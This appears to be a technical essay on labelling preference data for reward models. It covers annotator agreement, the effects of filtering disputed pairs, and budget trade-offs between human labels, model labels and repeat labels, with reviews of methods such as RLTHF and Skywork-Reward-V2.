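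Jin and colleagues report an alpha of 0.701 but don't say whether it includes the disputed samples, which could make a large difference. Suppose it covers only the samples they kept, the three possible labels (either response or a tie) were equally common, and the annotators gave three different labels to each disputed sample. If the researchers had checked the criteria first, alpha on everything the students labelled would have been about 0.47.

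Removing a sample because its criterion is too vague, or an annotator for carelessness, is easier to justify than removing either because of disagreement. Cheng and colleagues hid test pairs in 5% of the work and discarded the data of anyone who failed them, so their evidence of carelessness didn't depend on agreement over ordinary pairs. Rejecting work because it differs from the researchers' judgments, as BeaverTails did with whole batches, may also remove people who judged carefully but differently.

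### What a reward model loses when disputed pairs disappear

Dropping disputed pairs exaggerates the preferences that remain. Suppose a share p of people prefer response A and a project keeps a pair only when three annotators agree. Among the labels it keeps, the share that favour A is

p³ / ( p³ + (1 − p)³ )

If 60% of people prefer A, 77% of the retained labels favor A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these labels learns score gaps three times as large as the true ones. The ranking of the responses may stay the same, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model during training would have a third of its intended weight.

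The filter also removes some of the most informative pairs, those in which the better response is shorter, which could teach the reward model to tell quality from length. Suppose annotators favor both quality and length, and each adds one point to a response's score on the Bradley-Terry scale. When the better response is also longer, it leads by two points, and all three annotators agree on 68% of pairs. When the better response is shorter, the two influences cancel out, and they agree on only 25%. If the two kinds of pair were equally common before filtering, the better response is shorter in only 27% of the pairs that remain.

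A direct test would compare a reward model trained with the disputed pairs to one trained without them. *Reward Lightning* offers indirect evidence on the value of close comparisons. Cheng and colleagues report that when they added easy pairs to their data, such as real videos paired with generated ones, their reward model tended to rely on superficial signs and became less sensitive to subtle differences. They then limited the easy pairs' influence on training.

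They also compared the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a version that treats a tie as a third outcome. With their settings, two responses with equal scores have a two-thirds probability of a tie, so a tied pair teaches the model to give both responses similar scores. This version was more accurate on two benchmarks, although on pairs without ties accuracy rose only from 71.9% to 72.2% on one and from 56.4% to 59.9% on the other. A tie that everyone agrees on differs from a split vote, but both suggest that neither response is much better.

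Discarding items is easier to justify for a benchmark than for training data, because a benchmark needs correct answers. However, the remaining items are easier than ordinary ones, as in *RMB*'s gold set.

### What a dataset paper should report

A dataset paper should report agreement on the same items before and after each operation, and how many items and labels each operation removed. For a filter, this means one figure for all the labelled items and another for those that remain. For new guidelines, two comparable groups of annotators can label the same sample, one group using the old version and the other using the new, so that practice with the items doesn't affect the result.

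A project can test the finished labels by asking a new annotator to judge a random sample of the pairs without seeing those labels. The new annotator would match the coin-toss labels only half the time, however well the three selected annotators agreed. If single annotators are right 84% of the time and reviewed labels based on a majority of three are right 93% of the time, the new annotator should match 79% of the reviewed labels but only 73% of the single annotators' original labels. Detecting that difference would take about 270 pairs, or roughly $110 in wages at 40 cents per judgement. The project would still need a gold set to find errors that all the annotators make.

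## How should a labelling budget be divided between people, models and repeat labels?

For training data, a buyer usually gains more by labelling new pairs once than by labelling the same pairs several times. Repeat labels matter more in the test set. A human label can cost twenty times as much as a model's, so people should mainly label the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong, provided people label those pairs more accurately than the model does.

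### New pairs against repeat labels

If three annotators each label 70% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, all three will be right on 34.3% of pairs and exactly two on 44.1%, so the majority label will be right on 78.4%.

A label's usefulness for training a reward model is roughly (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the label is correct. This is 1 for a label that is always right and 0 for one chosen by coin toss. The formula follows from the earlier calculation of how many extra labels offset random noise.

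| Labels per pair | Accuracy | Information per pair | Information per label | Better than single labels if a new pair costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 78.4% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.4 labels |
| Three | 78.4% | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1 label |

The last column includes the cost of creating the pair. If creating a pair costs as much as c labels, labelling each pair once gives 0.16/(1 + c) units of information for the price of one label, and labelling it three times gives 0.32/(3 + c). The two are equal when c is about 1.

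Generating a pair of replies usually costs far less than having a person judge it. Two 300-token replies from Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about 0.6 cents, while a human judgement costs tens of cents. Repeat labels make more sense when prompts are scarce, for example when a specialist has to write each one.

The case for buying new pairs instead of repeat labels is stronger when annotators are more accurate. At 84% accuracy, three labels per pair are the better purchase only if a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a label. The case is weaker when the buyer records how each vote split, because a unanimous vote is more reliable than a vote of two to one. At 70% accuracy, a buyer who gives unanimous pairs more weight gets 0.37 units from three labels instead of 0.32, and the break-even cost of a pair falls to about half the price of a label.

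These figures assume that every pair has one right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, and that new pairs are as useful as the old ones. The last assumption fails if the new prompts are near-copies of those already in the dataset. Neither new pairs nor repeat labels correct a bias that all annotators share.

### Why test sets still need repeat labels

A reward model can average out random errors across thousands of training pairs, but errors in a test set distort its measured accuracy. Suppose one reward model is right on 80% of pairs and another on 90%. They score 62% and 66% against single labels that are 70% accurate. A buyer who knows the annotators' accuracy can calculate the models' true accuracy from these scores, but estimating the annotators' accuracy takes repeat labels or a gold set.

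Single labels also make it hard to find a reward model's individual mistakes. The better reward model would disagree with the label on 34% of pairs, and the label would be wrong in about four-fifths of those, so a developer reviewing the disagreements would mostly see annotators' errors.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, shows what a third label can add. Two annotators disagreed on 406 items, and the organizers bought a third label for 208 of them. They estimate that each annotator is right 78% of the time. When the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the third decides, so the final label is also right 78% of the time. When the first two agree, their label is right about 93% of the time under the same assumptions. If the first two agreed on the other 831 of the 1,039 items in the final set, about 90% of all the labels are right.

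### Predicting the value of a mixture

Routing means deciding whether a person or a model labels each pair. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI that chooses a whole mixture of human and model labels at once.

The researchers built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs with labels from both GPT-4 and crowdworkers. They made different mixtures of these labels, trained a reward model on each mixture, and recorded its RewardBench score. For each mixture, they counted how many of the human-labelled pairs had certain characteristics, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the score from these counts. This let them compare many more mixtures without training a reward model for each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

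The chosen mixture, with about 37% human labels, did better on RewardBench than the same dataset labelled entirely by people. The researchers found similar patterns in HelpSteer2, AlpacaFarm and ChatArena. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that people add little on simple prompts and may find the most complex ones as hard as the model does.

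The 37% does not include the cost of building the predictor, which needed human labels for the pairs that the mixture later assigned to GPT-4. A buyer saves money only if a predictor trained on one dataset works on the next.

RewardBench is also a narrow measure of success. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on seven newer benchmarks.

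### Finding the labels that are probably wrong

Another approach is to have a model label everything and then look for its mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the response GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
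3. They sort the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero means that the label is doubtful.
4. They reverse the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. People label pairs from the next part of the list.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the model labels with large gaps. They repeat each human label several times in the data so that the model labels do not drown it out, and leave out many of the doubtful model labels. They then return to the sorting step.

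The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of each of two datasets, Bai's conversations and Reddit summaries. With human labels for 6% of the conversations, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of them. The researchers then used the last reward model to relabel each full dataset and trained again, which raised accuracy to 91.8% for conversations and 89.6% for summaries.

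They also trained chatbots on each set of labels with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the chatbots' answers with those of a model that had not been trained on preferences.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
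| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The random baseline used as many human labels as the targeted method, but it had little chance of doing well. If a quarter of GPT-4o's labels are wrong, checking a random 6% of them corrects at most 1.5% of the dataset.

### Do 6–7% of the human labels suffice?

In these experiments, the targeted method did at least as well as full human labelling in the chatbot comparison. It led the human-labelled versions by only 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 independent test prompts per model, the margin of error on such a difference would be about four points.

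The percentages also refer to the whole dataset. Within the quarter that the researchers worked on, people labelled 24% of the conversations and 28% of the summaries. The figures don't include the human labels in the test set, which the researchers used to compare different fractions of the data and different numbers of rounds. A buyer would need some of those labels to know when to stop.

How human labels are used in training matters as much as how many there are. In one experiment, people labelled a further 1% of the conversation dataset in each of five rounds. The researchers repeated these human labels and left out doubtful model labels, and accuracy reached 87.7%. Without those two steps, it reached only 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%).

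The human labels in *RLTHF* also seem to have been cleaner or more predictable than ordinary ones. Its accuracy was near 90%, whereas reward models trained entirely on human labels in Lee and colleagues' experiments predicted only 72% to 79% of human choices. A real annotator would make mistakes, probably more on the difficult pairs that *RLTHF* selects, and the procedure would repeat those mistakes in the training data.

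The baselines also don't include a reward model trained only on the 6–7% of human labels, so it is unclear how much the remaining model labels add. The results are good evidence that targeted corrections beat random ones, but weaker evidence that a buyer who hires ordinary annotators could do without 93% of the human labels.

The method also misses errors that are part of the dominant pattern in the labels, because it searches for labels that clash with that pattern. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer responses, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and the biased labels get large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues guard against a badly misaligned labeller by having people check a sample of the most confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten pairs in a dataset of 10,000.

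### Human labels as examples for a panel of models

Human labels can also guide a model before it chooses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* applies this idea to 40 million public preference pairs, of which the team kept 26 million. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs in eight rounds.

In each round, the team tested its current reward model on human-verified pairs and searched for similar unlabelled pairs, taking more where the model was wrong or less confident. The team added one pair for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence, four for a correct prediction at 60%, and up to eight for an error. Several models then labelled each new pair repeatedly, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their votes.

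The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept a pair's existing label if the reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, the panel labelled the pair again, with human-verified examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it to filter the data.

Two experiments on the first round test how much the human labels contribute. In one, filtering new pairs with models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which the team says may be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. In the other, adding human-verified examples to the models' prompts gained 0.9 points over plain model labelling, so the examples provided part of the benefit of human labelling without a person reading each new pair.

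The second experiment compared ways of working for the same human annotators.

| What annotators had | Average reward model score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with model-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models as tools | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels is therefore too small to separate from differences in the data. Most of the benefit came from giving people time and tools to check answers. The protocol forbids annotators to leave the decision entirely to a language model, but their labels are still not independent of one.

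### When annotators see a suggested label

A cheaper way to combine human and model labelling is to show annotators the model's answer. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) did this for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor to BeaverTails with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They had found that human labels varied considerably even after annotators received extensive training, so they had GPT-4 recommend a label and write an analysis, which the annotators combined with their own reading.

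The researchers write that joint annotation significantly enhanced consistency, but they publish no comparison with annotators who worked without suggestions. In their appendix, they report that crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 83.8%, while GPT-4 and the researchers agreed 86.2%. They give no figure for agreement between crowdworkers. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers eventually matched the researchers 88% to 92% of the time. The available numbers therefore show no improvement, but the tasks are too different to conclude that consistency fell.

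Even a rise in agreement would be hard to interpret, because annotators may defer to the model's suggestion. A shared suggestion, like a shared first-stage label, can raise agreement without raising accuracy. If the model and unaided annotators are each right 75% of the time and annotators copy the model half the time, accuracy stays at 75%, but agreement between two annotators who see the same suggestions rises from 62.5% to 71.9%.

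The inspection procedure in *PKU-SafeRLHF* gave annotators a further reason to defer to GPT-4. In the first check, GPT-4 reviewed 20% of the finished labels, and any batch in which fewer than 80% passed went back for relabelling. Annotators who followed GPT-4's recommendations would have been less likely to have to relabel a batch.

Copying the model's suggestions can raise accuracy when the model is better than the annotator, but then the buyer is paying for a person who adds little. A buyer can measure copying by attaching wrong suggestions to gold pairs. If annotators normally get 16% of these pairs wrong but accept 40% of the wrong suggestions, they are copying about 29% of the time. Having annotators record a choice before they see the suggestion also guards against copying.

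### Deciding when one annotator is enough

A buyer can have a sample labelled twice before deciding whether the remaining items need a second label. For *SalamahBench*, an Arabic safety benchmark, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) had people check whether prompts were harmful. Two annotators labelled 500 items and agreed on 94.4%. The researchers then used one annotator for the rest, which cut the number of assignments by 47.7%. If the comparison is with labelling everything twice, that implies about 10,900 items in total.

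If the two annotators' errors are independent, 94.4% agreement means a single label is right about 97% of the time. But the prompts came from collections of harmful prompts, so nearly all of them were probably harmful, which would make high agreement less impressive. If both annotators had called 95% of them harmful, they would have agreed on 90.5% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.41. A buyer should therefore also check agreement on the rarer label before dropping the second annotator.

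The same researchers kept two annotators for a harder job, labelling a gold set of 1,440 model responses to test automatic safety classifiers. The two experts agreed on 85.8% of the safety labels (kappa 0.71). A third person settled the disagreements, which would have taken about 204 extra labels.

Annotators would rarely reach 94% agreement on preference pairs. For a training set, low agreement alone does not justify buying a second label for every pair, because labelling new pairs usually improves the reward model more. Having annotators label a small shared set of pairs can still show which annotators to keep.

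### Weighting annotators by reliability

If one annotator is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the first annotator's labels carry nine times as much information (0.36 against 0.04). Shifting work to the better annotator can therefore help more than collecting repeat labels from the other.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) estimates annotator reliability without a gold set. The method starts with a guess at the right answer for each pair. It then estimates how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie when the right answer is A, B or a tie, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the results settle. It removes pairs whose final answer is a tie from the training set.

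Each remaining pair gets a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If P is their reliability-weighted share of votes for one side, ignoring ties, then

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P), and weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The setting λ controls how much the weights differ. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

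The researchers added the method to three training techniques and tested each with two base models and two datasets. Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. For Llama 3 trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Using the reliability estimates alone gave 37.5% and using the weights alone gave 35.8%, so most of the gain came from choosing better labels and removing ties.

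That selection raised the share of MultiPref pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, which left 19% fewer pairs for training. It also requires buying several labels for each pair, which, according to the calculation for new pairs, is not the best use of the budget. A buyer could spend less by having several annotators label the same small sample, estimating each annotator's reliability from it, and using those estimates to assign the remaining work.

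Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores can be unstable for annotators with few labels. They also acknowledge that HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so they used each label's position in the record as a substitute. A more basic problem is that this method rates people with unusual but stable tastes as unreliable. Weighting then moves the dataset towards the majority's taste, which may not be what the buyer wants.

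### A worked budget for 10,000 pairs

The following budget compares several ways to label 10,000 pairs of ordinary chatbot responses. The prices come from earlier estimates, and the accuracies are illustrative assumptions.

- A human judgement takes two minutes at $12 an hour. With a one-third platform fee it costs 53 cents, and the buyer keeps every label.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 judges each pair in both orders with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, for 2.5 cents. It always produces a usable label.
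- People and the model are each right on 80% of pairs overall, and annotators make independent errors.
- A routing method flags the hardest fifth of the pairs. People are right on 70% of these and the model on 55%. On the rest, people are right 82.5% of the time and the model 86.25%.
- Every option includes a random test set of 500 further pairs with three human labels each, at a cost of $800.
- The totals leave out staff time, the cost of developing the routing method, and about $60 for generating the responses.

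| Labels for the 10,000 training pairs | Total cost | Correct training labels |
|---|---|---|
| One person per pair | $6,130 | 80% |
| Three people per pair | $16,800 | 89% |
| Model only | $1,050 | 80% |
| Model, with a random fifth labelled by one person | $2,120 | 80% |
| Model, with the flagged fifth labelled by one person | $2,120 | 83% |
| Model, with the flagged fifth labelled by three people | $4,250 | 85% |

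Sending the flagged pairs to one person adds three percentage points of accuracy for about $1,070. The gain depends entirely on people being right more often than the model, which is right on only 55% of those pairs.

If 7% of the human labels were enough, as in *RLTHF*, people would label only 700 pairs and the total cost would fall to about $1,420. That assumption is risky at this scale because the first rounds would use a quarter of the dataset, or 2,500 pairs, and Xu and colleagues found that working on too small a share of the data could limit accuracy.

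Even the better routed option may not be worth the money if the model's errors are random. The same $1,070 would generate and label about 34,000 more pairs with Sonnet 5.5, and a reward model could learn more from those than from 2,000 human labels. At these prices, the main reason to pay people for training labels is to correct systematic errors, which more model labels would reinforce.

Suppose the model's errors come mostly from a preference for longer responses, and it is right on only 35% of the flagged pairs but 91.25% of the others. It is still right on 80% overall, but routing the flagged pairs to one person now raises accuracy to 87%, for the same $1,070. A reward model would have learned the same bias, so its score gaps might not flag these pairs. The buyer could instead send people the pairs in which the model chose a much longer response.

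The random test set helps the buyer find out which case applies. If the shorter response is better in a fifth of all pairs, about 100 of the 500 test pairs will be of that kind. That is more than enough to distinguish a model that labels 35% of them correctly from one that labels 80% correctly.
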